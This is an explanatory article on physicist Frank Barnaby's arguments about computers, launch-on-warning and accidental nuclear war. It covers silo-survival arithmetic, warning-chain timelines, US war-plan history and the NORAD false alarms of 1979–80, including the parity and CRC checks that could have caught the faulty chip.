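# Frank Barnaby on computers, launch-on-warning and the risk of accidental nuclear war

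## Who was Frank Barnaby, and what is launch-on-warning?

Frank Barnaby (1927–2020) was a British nuclear physicist who spent most of his working life writing about nuclear weapons and how to control them. He argued that advances in military technology, including computers, were making nuclear war more likely. This danger included accidental nuclear war, which no government intends and which starts through technical failure, human error or a misreading of the other side. Barnaby worked from 1951 to 1957 at the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment at Aldermaston, the centre of Britain's warhead programme, then lectured at University College London until 1967. In the late 1960s he was executive secretary of the Pugwash Conferences, which bring scientists from rival countries together to discuss arms control.

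From 1971 to 1981, Barnaby directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes data on the world's armaments. SIPRI's obituary credits him with supervising its yearbook and convening experts around the 1975 and 1980 review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He was then a guest professor at VU University Amsterdam (1981–85), took up a chair of international relations at the University of Minnesota in 1985, and from 1994 advised the Oxford Research Group, a British peace-research organisation, on nuclear matters. His books on automated warfare came out in the 1980s, when Americans were openly arguing about a practice called launch-on-warning.

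### Deterrence and the vulnerable silo

Launch-on-warning means firing missiles in retaliation after sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead has exploded. The case for it starts from the theory of deterrence, which Phillips describes in *No Launch on Warning*, a paper against the practice. In this theory, a potential attacker holds back if convinced that retaliation would be so devastating that attacking would be irrational. Enough weapons must therefore survive an attack to retaliate with. Strategists use "first strike" to mean an attack intended to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. It is the extreme case of counterforce, the targeting of weapons and command posts rather than cities.

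The United States kept its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in hardened underground silos, and for some years these looked safe. Better accuracy changed that. Analysts measure accuracy by the "circular error probable", or CEP, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads aimed at a point will fall. The standard formula for a silo's chance of surviving one warhead that arrives and explodes is

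P(survival) = 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

where R is the distance at which the explosion destroys the silo. If R equals the CEP, the silo has an even chance. Halve the CEP and its chance drops to one in sixteen. An attacker who wanted the same result from a bigger explosion would need roughly eight times the yield, because R grows only with the cube root of yield. Builder, Kephart and Laupa (1975), in *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a secret report by the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force, concluded that silo hardness and warhead size would matter rather little once Soviet CEPs reached about 1,000 feet. Estimates at the time ran from 6,000 feet down to 1,500, with projections as low as 600.

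Multiple warheads put the defender at a greater disadvantage, because an attacker whose missiles can each attack several silos can hope to destroy more missiles than it uses. In *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study for the US arms control agency, McDonnell Douglas analysts saw no appreciable threat to the silos that year. But they calculated that by 1976 a strike could destroy 85 per cent of the silos that housed the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, if the Soviet Union pursued multiple warheads for one missile type and better accuracy for another.

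People disputed these projections. Builder and colleagues pointed out that warheads arriving close together tend to wreck one another, so an attacker could not credibly send three at the same silo in a single wave. Destroying the ICBMs would also not disarm the United States, which had bombers and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Still, a president who accepted the projections had to choose between waiting out an attack, perhaps losing most of the land-based force, and launching that force within half an hour. Launching early made Soviet accuracy irrelevant, since the incoming warheads would hit empty silos. But the president would have to decide in minutes, based on sensor data, whether to fire weapons that nobody could call back.

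### From the satellite to the silo

*Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a Congressional Budget Office study, gives the fullest public description of the American warning chain around 1980, from the first sensor to the launch order. The chain began with three satellites about 21,000 nautical miles up, each fixed over one point on the equator, whose infrared sensors detected missile launches. Next, ground radars in Greenland, Alaska and northern England covered ICBMs, and newer ones in Massachusetts and California covered SLBMs. The Defense Department required data from two different kinds of sensor to detect and confirm an attack. The satellites gave the earlier warning because they covered the launch areas directly, while the radars covered only the approaches and mostly served to check the satellite warning.

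Computers at ground stations processed the satellite data, and further data processors handled warning messages at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that assesses warnings of air and missile attack on North America. People then evaluated the warnings at the headquarters, which was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's commander was mainly responsible for the evaluation. His headquarters would confer with the Strategic Air Command in Omaha, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and with the Pentagon's military command centre to decide whether the warning was valid and how large the attack was. If the officers were confident that the warning was real, they would alert and brief the president and the secretary of defense.

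Only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons. His order would go out as a short coded message, and the forces were ready to carry out any message that met rigid specifications. Each two-man Minuteman crew, which was responsible for ten silos, would decode the message, check that it was authentic and launch.

Around 1980, machines did the detection and data processing, while people evaluated the warning, conferred, decided whether to launch and carried out the launch. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’* warned of a different system, supposedly under consideration by the Pentagon, that would leave the launch decision "entirely to machines", with at most a yes-or-no for the president. That does not match the chain the Congressional Budget Office described, but the people in that chain did depend heavily on the machines. Apart from intelligence reports and their sense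 of the international situation, everything they had to judge reached them through the sensors and computers.

### How many minutes?

Decision time is the minutes leaders have between a credible warning and the last moment at which a launch order would still take effect. It can be estimated as the attacking missile's flight time minus the time the sensors need to detect the launch and the time the defender's own missiles need to receive an order and get clear. This time has to cover confirmation, the commanders' conference, finding and briefing the president, and the decision.

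Hamre and colleagues gave flight times of about 30 minutes for an ICBM and 15 or less for an SLBM. Ashton Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, gave only 10 minutes for a missile fired from a submarine just off the coast. The McDonnell Douglas analysts expected satellites to detect a launch after about a minute. The RAND analysts reported an estimate that Minuteman launch procedures "could be modified" to put the missiles at a safe altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Later summaries tend to leave out the "could", though the figure was a somewhat optimistic estimate of what the force might achieve.

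| Minutes | ICBM attack | SLBM attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 10–15 |
| Less satellite detection | 1 | 1 |
| Less order, launch and climb to safety | 7 | 7 |
| Left for confirming, conferring and deciding | 22 | 2–7 |

Most of the 22 minutes pass before the president hears anything definite. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), the early-warning radars gave at least 15 minutes' notice. Assuming 15 minutes, confirmation from this second kind of sensor arrives halfway through the flight, at minute 15. The last useful order has to go out by minute 23, which leaves eight minutes for the rest of the assessment, the conference, the briefing and the decision.

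Estimates of the president's share of that time are similar. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, estimated that President Jimmy Carter would have had three to seven minutes if one of the period's false alarms had reached him. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of launch-on-warning, put the limit at 10 minutes in an article in The Japan Times (2017).

The time needed to launch is the least certain part of the calculation. In 1971 the McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed four minutes to format and send the order, 11 for the crews to decode, verify and execute it, and about two and a half for the missiles to fly clear. On that total of seventeen and a half minutes, the order would have to be given by about minute 12, before the radars had confirmed anything. Blair, who served in the early 1970s, later told the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental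 group that publishes declassified records, that the 11 minutes were out of date and that launching took three at most. With his figure, the president and his commanders would have five or six minutes after radar confirmation before they had to give the order.

A submarine attack would leave little time to launch on any plausible set of figures. Builder and colleagues themselves judged that a launch might come in time against ICBMs but not against SLBMs. They thought, however, that Soviet SLBMs were too inaccurate to destroy silos. The missiles were more likely to be used against Washington, the command posts and the bomber bases, or in a "pindown", in which warheads exploding high above the silos would destroy the Minutemen as they rose, until the Soviet ICBMs arrived. McDonnell Douglas estimated that a 20-minute pindown could require 600 missiles on station, and therefore a fleet of 56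 submarines, which the Soviet Union could not have for at least five years.

The people who had to decide were in more immediate danger. A mid-1981 Pentagon study, published by the National Security Archive, considered an attack on American forces already at full alert. It assumed that the first strikes on the command system would come three and a half minutes after the first submarine-launched missile left the water. The study found no combination of equipment and procedure fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time. A surprise attack could be worse, because the 1971 analysts thought that just assembling the leadership and working out who was in charge might take hours.

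### How the option entered American war plans

The declassified records also call launch-on-warning "launch under attack", but they use that term inconsistently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as a launch after warning and "prior to first impact", which is the same as launch-on-warning. According to Blair, the Strategic Air Command reserved the term for a launch that waited for firmer confirmation of an attack. Others have used it to mean a launch that waits for an actual explosion. In the war plans described below, it has the Joint Chiefs' meaning.

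Officials discussed launch-on-warning well before they had the equipment for it. In 1959 the scientist Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors might give enough notice to fire missiles before an attack destroyed them. A few years later, according to a witness, Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, angrily told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the job. The Strategic Air Command returned to the idea in 1968. Its planners, worried about pindown, concluded that "fire on warning" was the best military answer to it, though "politically unacceptable" for the time being. They hoped new sensors and quicker command procedures would soften the objection.

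The satellites of the early 1970s carried the sensors. Blair remembered practising launch-on-warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. The government publicly distanced itself from the strategy, and in 1972 President Nixon rejected "sole reliance" on it. But at a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials privately preferred to leave the Soviet Union unsure whether the United States would launch on warning.

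The option became formal under President Carter. A Defense Department study of June 1978 apparently found that the United States already had a working capability. According to the study, a credible capability might strengthen deterrence but was not an acceptable substitute for better-protected missiles. The study stated that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, still supported the option, and on 1 October 1979 a launch-under-attack option using only Minuteman missiles entered the national war plan, then called SIOP-5D. Planners widened it during the 1980s to include bombers and submarine missiles.

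SIOP-5D added launch-on-warning to the prepared attacks from which a president could choose, but it did not commit the United States to using it. A commitment would have meant a standing rule that a confirmed warning leads to a launch, and neither Carter nor his successor made one. Carter's Presidential Directive 59, of 1980, provided for pre-planned launch-on-warning options but did not make the practice US policy. Ronald Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 made it policy not "to rely on" launch-on-warning in an "irrevocable manner", and the same passage called for leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what the United States would do. This ambiguity was deliberate, since the possibility of an early launch could deter a Soviet first strike without committing the president to launching early.

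The president's freedom to wait in practice is harder to judge. Blair recalled that in the early 1970s, years before the option appeared in the war plan, "the whole force and command system were geared to this timing". A president woken with eight minutes to decide would have been legally free to wait, but the crews, procedures and missiles would all have been ready for a quick launch, and his advisers would have been telling him that the silos might be destroyed within 15 minutes.

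## What did Barnaby argue about computers and nuclear war?

Two years before he took over SIPRI, Barnaby wrote the essay *The need for arms control* (1969) for the Fabian Society, a British socialist think tank. He accepted that states would keep military power for the foreseeable future and asked how they could manage it to minimise the risk of war. By the mid-1970s he still expected wars to continue, but he now saw this as a reason to abolish nuclear weapons.

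He made that case in *The Need for Nuclear Disarmament*, an essay in *Snage i putovi rata i mira* ("Forces and Ways of War and Peace"), a collection the Montenegrin Academy of Sciences and Arts has put online. Judging by the treaties and conferences he mentions, he wrote it between May 1975 and March 1976. The essay's four section titles match the chapter titles of Barnaby's *Nuclear Disarmament or Nuclear War?* (1975), an illustrated SIPRI booklet for the general public, so it is probably a version of that booklet.

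### The case in the mid-1970s

Barnaby repeated President Kennedy's warning that a full-scale nuclear war was less likely to start deliberately than through "miscalculation, madness or accident". He thought miscalculation would be most dangerous if two smaller nuclear-armed states, perhaps in the Middle East, began a limited nuclear war that drew in the superpowers. By madness he meant a political leader in an irrational state of mind. He said almost nothing about how an accident would happen, and the essay does not mention faulty computers or misread radar screens.

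Barnaby came closest to discussing warning systems when he reviewed existing treaties. A 1971 US–Soviet agreement required each side to notify the other at once if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, or if an accident might set off a nuclear weapon. He also thought the "hot line" between Washington and Moscow, used in Middle East crises in 1967, 1970 and 1973, was clearly valuable for reducing the risk of unintended war. He had less faith in a 1973 agreement to consult whenever nuclear war threatened, because the United States put its forces on nuclear alert during that year's Middle East war.

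In the essay, Barnaby answered the objection that disarmament is pointless because governments would still know how to build the weapons. He replied that rebuilding an arms industry takes time and is hard to hide, and that any delay gives a peaceful settlement a chance. The risk of use, he wrote, is greatest when weapons are "available for use at a moment's notice in the heat of a crisis". He was referring to the time it takes to manufacture weapons, which is much longer than the minutes between a warning and a launch. His reasoning also applies to missiles on alert, and earlier in the essay he wondered how people could rest easily with thousands of weapons in that state.

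His main argument was about probability. He held that the chance of someone using nuclear weapons "sooner or later" was unacceptably high, and that even a very low chance would be unacceptable given the consequences. He gave no figure, but a simple formula shows how small risks add up. If the chance of nuclear war is p in any one year and stays constant, the chance of at least one war in n years is

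P(war within n years) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A constant risk of 1 per cent a year comes to about 40 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over a century. Barnaby would have rejected the assumption that the risk stays constant, because he expected the danger to grow as more countries acquired nuclear weapons and as the weapons themselves improved. Someone who thinks governments learn from each crisis can also reject it, but would expect the risk to fall.

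Supporters of deterrence answered that owning nuclear weapons makes governments careful. Barnaby pointed out that the nuclear powers, with the possible exception of China, opposed the spread of the weapons, which implied that they did not trust other governments to be careful. This is a good argument against the claim that the weapons make every government careful, though a government could consistently believe that five nuclear powers are manageable and 30 are not. Barnaby's argument about deterrence itself was weaker. He said nobody could prove that nuclear weapons had ever prevented a war, but he offered no proof for his own claim that they were no longer the main thing keeping the Americans and Soviets from fighting.

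Technology was a secondary theme for Barnaby at this stage. He wrote that periods of rough parity between the superpowers never lasted, because new weapons kept upsetting the balance. The worst case would be if this happened during a severe crisis, with an irresponsible leader in power. He gave better accuracy as an example of an advance that would multiply the danger. He criticised SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, for limiting the number of missile launchers but not accuracy or the number of warheads per missile.

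### From deterrence to nuclear war-fighting

By 1980 Barnaby was emphasising technology much more. His book *Prospects for Peace* (1980) opens with a chapter called "Why the Probability of a Nuclear War is Increasing", and a later chapter is titled "From Nuclear Deterrence to Nuclear War Fighting". He used "nuclear war-fighting" to mean strategies for fighting a nuclear war rather than only deterring one. The publisher's summary and the table of contents outline the book but don't include his reasoning.

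Barnaby explained his reasoning in SIPRI's yearbook, *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1981). He wrote its Foreword and Introduction, and co-wrote a chapter on nuclear weapons and missile defence with his colleague Bhupendra Jasani. That chapter's headings cover the weapons of the five nuclear powers and the two superpowers' missile-defence programmes, but not warning systems or accidents.

In the Introduction Barnaby wrote that greater accuracy and more warheads per missile put "an increased premium on a first strike". He gave no numerical example, but the formula for silo survival can illustrate the point. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, each missile carries one warhead, and a warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo. An attacker who fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while the victim has 500. If each missile instead carries three warheads and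 the CEP is halved, each warhead has a 15-in-16 chance of destroying a silo. The attacker can then target every silo with a third of its missiles and destroy about 940 of them, leaving it with about 670 missiles against the victim's 60 or so. A real attack would go less smoothly, but in this example the changes turn a first strike against land-based missiles from a disadvantage into an advantage.

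Missile defence would increase the temptation to strike first, since the attacker would have to stop only the weapons that survived. Barnaby therefore considered renewed interest in missile defence a significant trend of the 1980s. High-energy lasers could not yet track and hit fast targets at long range, but he reported that many experts expected someone to solve the problem eventually.

He thought weapons like these would look better suited to fighting a nuclear war than to deterring one. They would push governments towards war-fighting strategies, which would make a nuclear world war more likely. He was especially worried about Europe, where NATO planned to deploy 464 ground-launched cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles from 1983. The Soviet Union had already deployed about 180 SS-20s, aimed at targets in Europe and China.

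Computers play only a small part in this argument. Barnaby listed "command, control, communications and intelligence", which depends on computers, alongside missile accuracy and anti-submarine warfare as improvements that add up to a capability for fighting a nuclear war. The danger in this passage comes from systems that work well. Commanders who can follow the course of a nuclear exchange, choose new targets and stay in touch with their forces have more reason to believe that they can manage one. False alarms from computers are a different danger, and the two can call for opposite responses, because better equipment should reduce false alarms but could also make a planned nuclear war look more feasible.

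NORAD's computers produced false warnings of Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980, which the National Security Archive later documented in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Barnaby's Introduction, a review of military developments in 1980, does not mention them. His chapter "Microelectronics in War" appeared in *Microelectronics and Society* (1982), a report to the Club of Rome, an international group that studies long-term global problems. Judging by its title, this chapter is the most likely of his texts to deal directly with military computers. Neither the mid-1970s essay nor the 1981 Foreword and Introduction discusses launch-on-warning or computer error, and the summaries and contents lists of his 1980, 1982 and 1986 publications do not give his views on either subject.

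### The argument in five premises

A full argument that better missiles could lead to accidental nuclear war needs five steps. Barnaby stated some of them, and the others are a reconstruction.

1. Accurate missiles with several warheads reward the side that strikes first. Barnaby states this in the 1981 Introduction.
2. Fear of a first strike shortens decision time, because it pushes governments towards launch-on-warning. This step is reconstructed.
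3. Leaders with only minutes to decide have to rely on computers to tell them whether an attack is under way. This step is also reconstructed.
4. Computers and people make mistakes. Barnaby states half of this. He wrote in the mid-1970s that governments could not be relied on to behave rationally and that war might come about by accident, but he did not discuss errors by computers.
5. The risk of unintended nuclear war therefore rises. Barnaby states that nuclear war was becoming more probable, and that it could begin by accident. The claim that accidents were becoming more probable because of shorter decision time and reliance on computers is reconstructed.

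In 1981 Barnaby argued that better weapons make a first strike more attractive, that governments then adopt strategies for fighting a nuclear war, and that such a war becomes more likely. This argument is shorter than the reconstructed one and does not depend on an accident, though both begin with the same step. Changes in policy could have affected the two arguments differently. If both superpowers had given up launch-on-warning, a false alarm would have been far less dangerous, but this would have done little about Barnaby's stated worry, because the accurate missiles and the plans for using them would have remained. If both had moved their missiles from silos to submarines that the other side could not find, both arguments would have become weaker, since a first strike would no longer have offered an advantage.

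This affects how much credit Barnaby should get as a forecaster. Evidence that warning computers failed supports the fourth premise of the reconstructed argument, but does not by itself support his claim that new weapons were drawing governments towards fighting a nuclear war on purpose.

### Was military science out of control?

In the 1981 Foreword, Barnaby described military science as "now essentially out of the control of the political leaders". He wrote that the great powers had put huge resources into it and that it had produced weapons people would see as more suitable for fighting than for deterrence. He found this the most alarming thing to emerge from the SIPRI yearbooks.

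Later, in the Introduction, he suggested nearly the opposite. The improvement in counterforce weapons might be "a conscious and reasonably well-managed effort" by each side to gain a superiority it could use politically, rather than the result of "blind technological momentum." He added that deterrence could not provide that kind of advantage, and that governments still wanted to get as much political use as possible out of their nuclear weapons.

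Barnaby may have been summarising his colleague Allan Krass, who wrote the yearbook's second chapter. The contents list for that chapter covers the same technologies, from missile accuracy to command and intelligence systems, and includes the heading "Is technology out of control?", followed by one on the irony that "the system works". Barnaby lists these technologies with the words "as we have seen" and qualifies his conclusion with "may". The Foreword, in which he wrote "in my opinion", is probably the better guide to what he believed. It is also consistent with his essay of the mid-1970s, in which he wrote that once a new system existed, strong pressures built up to deploy it, and leaders who had no obvious strategic justification had to invent one.

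Both accounts could be partly right, since a government may want superiority in general without choosing, or even keeping track of, the projects that produce it. But the remedy depends on which account is closer to the truth. Barnaby's appeal in the Foreword for politicians to take back control makes sense if they have lost control of scientists and weapons programmes. If they are instead running the arms race deliberately and fairly well, someone has to persuade or force them to want something else.

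### The automated battlefield

Barnaby's best-known work on computers in war is mostly about conventional fighting. According to a review of *The Automated Battlefield* in the American book-trade magazine Publishers Weekly (1986), he believed that warfare could become completely automated within 20 or 30 years, with machines and computerised missiles fighting without direct human intervention. The book also covered "Star Wars", President Reagan's programme for ballistic missile defence.

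A blurb for the book (1986) gives people a larger role. Commanders watch mechanised drones on video screens and base their strategies on unmanned aircraft, reconnaissance satellites and underground sensors. The two descriptions are compatible if "no direct human intervention" means that no soldiers take part in the fighting but people still direct it from a distance. That forecast is much weaker than one in which machines also choose whom to attack.

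Counting from 1986, the forecast period ended between 2006 and 2016. By then armed drones were in regular use, but human crews operated them, and soldiers were still fighting on the ground in every major war. This suggests that Barnaby overestimated how quickly armies would take people out of combat. It does not strictly refute his claim, because the reviewer reported it as a claim about what "could" happen.

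He also raised two moral problems with such a war. Machines might not be able to tell combatants from civilians, and a world that let them kill people "with nonchalance and without regret" might be entering an age of "new barbarism". Both problems concern delegating killing to machines, which connects the book to fears about automatic nuclear launch. But the review describes a forecast about battlefields, and nothing in it shows Barnaby predicting that computers would take over the decision to start a nuclear war.

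Publishers Weekly liked the book and called its case for a different kind of defence persuasive, but the reviewer reported its forecast of automated war without judging whether it was realistic. Albert Bottoms (1987) reviewed the book for a professional military audience in the *Naval War College Review*, a journal of the US Navy's graduate college.

### Barnaby's remedies

The Publishers Weekly reviewer found "conventional non-provocative defensive deterrence" persuasive. In general, a non-provocative defence uses forces that can stop an invasion but cannot easily mount one, typically short-range anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles rather than long-range bombers and large tank armies. In theory, a neighbour with nothing to fear from such forces has no reason to attack them first. *The Automated Battlefield* (1986) offers practical ways to move away from nuclear deterrence, according to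 a bookseller's summary, so Barnaby apparently meant conventional defence to take over at least part of the role of nuclear weapons.

This was a change of emphasis from the mid-1970s, when Barnaby listed non-provocative strategies among the confidence-building measures that supporters of arms control recommended as a first step. His own goal then was to abolish nuclear weapons as part of a comprehensive programme of disarmament, and he thought time spent negotiating partial measures was wasted. He believed smaller countries could put pressure on the great powers, but he placed most of his hope in public opinion.

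Barnaby's example was the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. An American test in 1954 had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and in 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear device ever tested, equal to 58 million tons of TNT. Public alarm about radioactive fallout then overcame the objections of groups with an interest in continued testing. By his own account, though, the treaty did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers kept testing underground at about the same rate. The episode shows that public pressure can force governments to stop something people can see and fear, but it is weaker evidence that the public could make them give up the weapons themselves.

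By 1981 Barnaby had become more sympathetic to partial agreements. In the mid-1970s he had complained that the proposed SALT II agreement would define the nuclear arms race rather than limit it, but he later called the US Senate's failure to ratify it the year's greatest disappointment for anyone who wanted to control the race. He also called for a disarmament conference of European states, because at least 10,000 nuclear weapons were ready for use against targets in Europe.

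Disarmament would prevent accidental nuclear war by eliminating the weapons, but it was the slowest remedy available. Barnaby expected no actual nuclear disarmament before the end of the 1980s unless strong pressure brought it forward. Until then, the danger of an unintended war would depend on the kind of limited measure he had little patience for in the mid-1970s. His own essay contains a good argument for such measures, because he thought the hot line, a partial agreement that destroyed no weapons, had made war by mistake less likely.

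## What went wrong in the false alarms of 1979–80?

Between October 1979 and June 1980, officers in the American warning system called in senior commanders four times to judge whether missiles were heading for North America. NORAD's own computers caused two of these alarms, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, and the June fault recurred three days later. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) concentrated on the June failures but also described how the system handled the false indications it received every day.

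### Routine indications and real alarms

Some events in the atmosphere and on the ground look like a missile launch to the satellites' infrared sensors. When the sensors picked up something of this kind, duty officers at four command posts discussed it in a Missile Display Conference. The posts were NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. If a threat seemed possible, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. The last step was a Missile Attack Conference, which would include the president. Hart and Goldwater gave these counts:

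| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack | 0 | 0 |

The published total for 1977–84 is 20,784 false indications, or about seven a day. More than 5 per cent needed a second look, roughly one every three days. In the 18 months covered by the table, there was roughly one Threat Assessment Conference for every thousand conferences at the level below, and nobody had ever called a Missile Attack Conference. Apart from the two computer failures, the Threat Assessment Conferences concerned real objects. In October 1979 a falling rocket body was mistaken on radar for a submarine-launched missile, and in March 1980 one of four Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise had an unusual projected impact area.

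These large totals are little guide to computer faults, because the routine conferences all followed either something the sensors had really picked up or a change in how the sensors were set up. NORAD's spokesmen thought that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept a record of it before June 1980.

### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes an unmistakable pattern, with missiles heading for command centres, bombers and silos. The display was convincing because it came from a test scenario written to look like an all-out attack.

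How the scenario reached the live displays is still unclear. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, gave the usual explanation that someone fed a test tape into a computer mistakenly connected to the operational system. The declassified records are less specific. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation was "inexplicably transferred" to the regular display. Engineers could not reproduce the failure. Four months later, NORAD's commander still did not know whether to blame a person, a computer or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

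Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode in a report to President Carter. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, passed it on with a covering memo, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds. NORAD's display showed more than 200 SLBMs on their way, but the radars that should have seen them were working normally and had detected none. The satellites were also working and showed no launches. A Threat Assessment Conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes, though the test data had run for only three.

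Before then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president or Brown on board. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, added that bomber and missile forces "went on full alert". But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but his account is more credible because he was writing in secret and admitted the other launches.

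Brown concluded that the system had corrected its errors before they could spread. The White House was less satisfied. According to *National Security Policy*, a State Department collection of official records, Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called Brown's report "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and said nobody could tell from it what had happened. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained that, by all reports, nobody had told Carter or Brown about the alarm. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign. But Carter wrote on Brown's report that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately".

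### 3 and 6 June 1980

The next failure first appeared briefly on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command centre's showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, though NORAD began a technical investigation.

Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pieced together the events of the following week from several official chronologies, which disagree in places. At about 2.25 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two SLBMs heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first warning, SAC's duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. At 2.28 NORAD said that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

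Then the numbers returned, with SAC's screen showing 2,020 ICBMs at 2.31 and the Pentagon's showing 200 SLBMs at 2.37. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Missile Display Conference at 2.39. Soon afterwards his screen showed 220 ICBMs, all supposedly already landed. At 2.49 he raised the discussion to a Threat Assessment Conference, which triggered the launch of Pacific Command's airborne command post. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position, but a senior officer held it on the ground. The conference ended at 2.57 and SAC's alert a minute later. Borning wrote that the alert was cancelled after three minutes and 12 seconds, which is about when NORAD first reported the all-clear. The whole incident lasted 33 minutes.

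Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the reports were false, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. In the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's figures. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that many officers took this alarm less seriously than the one in November.

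If so, it is hard to see why the incident went on for so long. Hart and Goldwater said the Threat Assessment Conference was held to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig found this "way too generous". According to a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, NORAD had judged the information false at about 2.40, nine minutes before the conference began. Podvig thinks the officers were following their checklists, which did not cover a display that nobody trusted.

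After the first alarm, NORAD installed software to catch the error and returned its computers to the configuration they had been in during the alarm, hoping that the fault would recur. It did on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new software failed to stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, and its crews started their engines again. This time the alarm led only to a Missile Display Conference, which ended four minutes after the first false report. SAC kept its crews on alert for another 13 minutes, even though NORAD had spent three days looking for this fault.

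### How a zero became an attack

NORAD sent messages to the other command posts all the time, to check that the lines were working. These filler messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A small computer called a communications multiplexer put them together. When one of its chips, a type numbered 74175 that cost 46 cents, began to fail, it replaced some of the zeros with 2s. A simplified message with one field for each kind of missile shows the effect:

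| | SLBMs | ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Filler message as intended | 000 | 0000 |
| The same message after the fault | 200 | 2020 |

The second line is exactly what NORAD would have sent if it had detected 200 SLBMs and 2,020 ICBMs, so the receiving computer displayed an attack. If the filler had been a plain line test with no space for a number of missiles, the same fault would have produced a garbled test message. The posts showed different figures because the 2s turned up at random in different fields in the message format and on different lines. NORAD's own screen got its information by another route and never showed the false figures. Its officers could truthfully say they saw no attack, but they could not see what their computer was sending everyone else.

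A simple check could have caught the error. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit turns a 0 into a 2. Suppose the sender adds a fifth bit, called a parity bit, to each digit so that the number of ones is always even. A 0 is sent as 00000. If it arrives as 00100, the receiver counts a single one and rejects the message. But parity misses an error that turns 0 into 9, which is 1001, because two wrong bits leave the count even. This matters because the 9,000 missiles of 28 May do not fit the official account of stray 2s, as Podvig pointed out, and neither do the six missiles that the Pentagon's screen showed on 6 June.

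A cyclic redundancy check is stronger. The sender treats the whole message as one long binary number, divides it by an agreed number using a special form of division, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainder differs. Both methods work only if the check is calculated before the message reaches the faulty part, because a check calculated afterwards would match the wrong digits.

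These techniques were standard by 1980, but NORAD used none of them on these messages. In a shorter essay also called *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning called this "a grave oversight". He considered the June false alarms the result of a design error as well as a hardware failure, since designers of any large system have to expect that some component will break. He argued that better engineering would not remove every kind of fault, because designers cannot foresee every situation. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Proving that the program met its specification would not have helped, because the specification's writers had not thought of the moon.

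The explanation that a 46-cent chip had failed was also less certain than it sounds. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### Which alarm woke Brzezinski?

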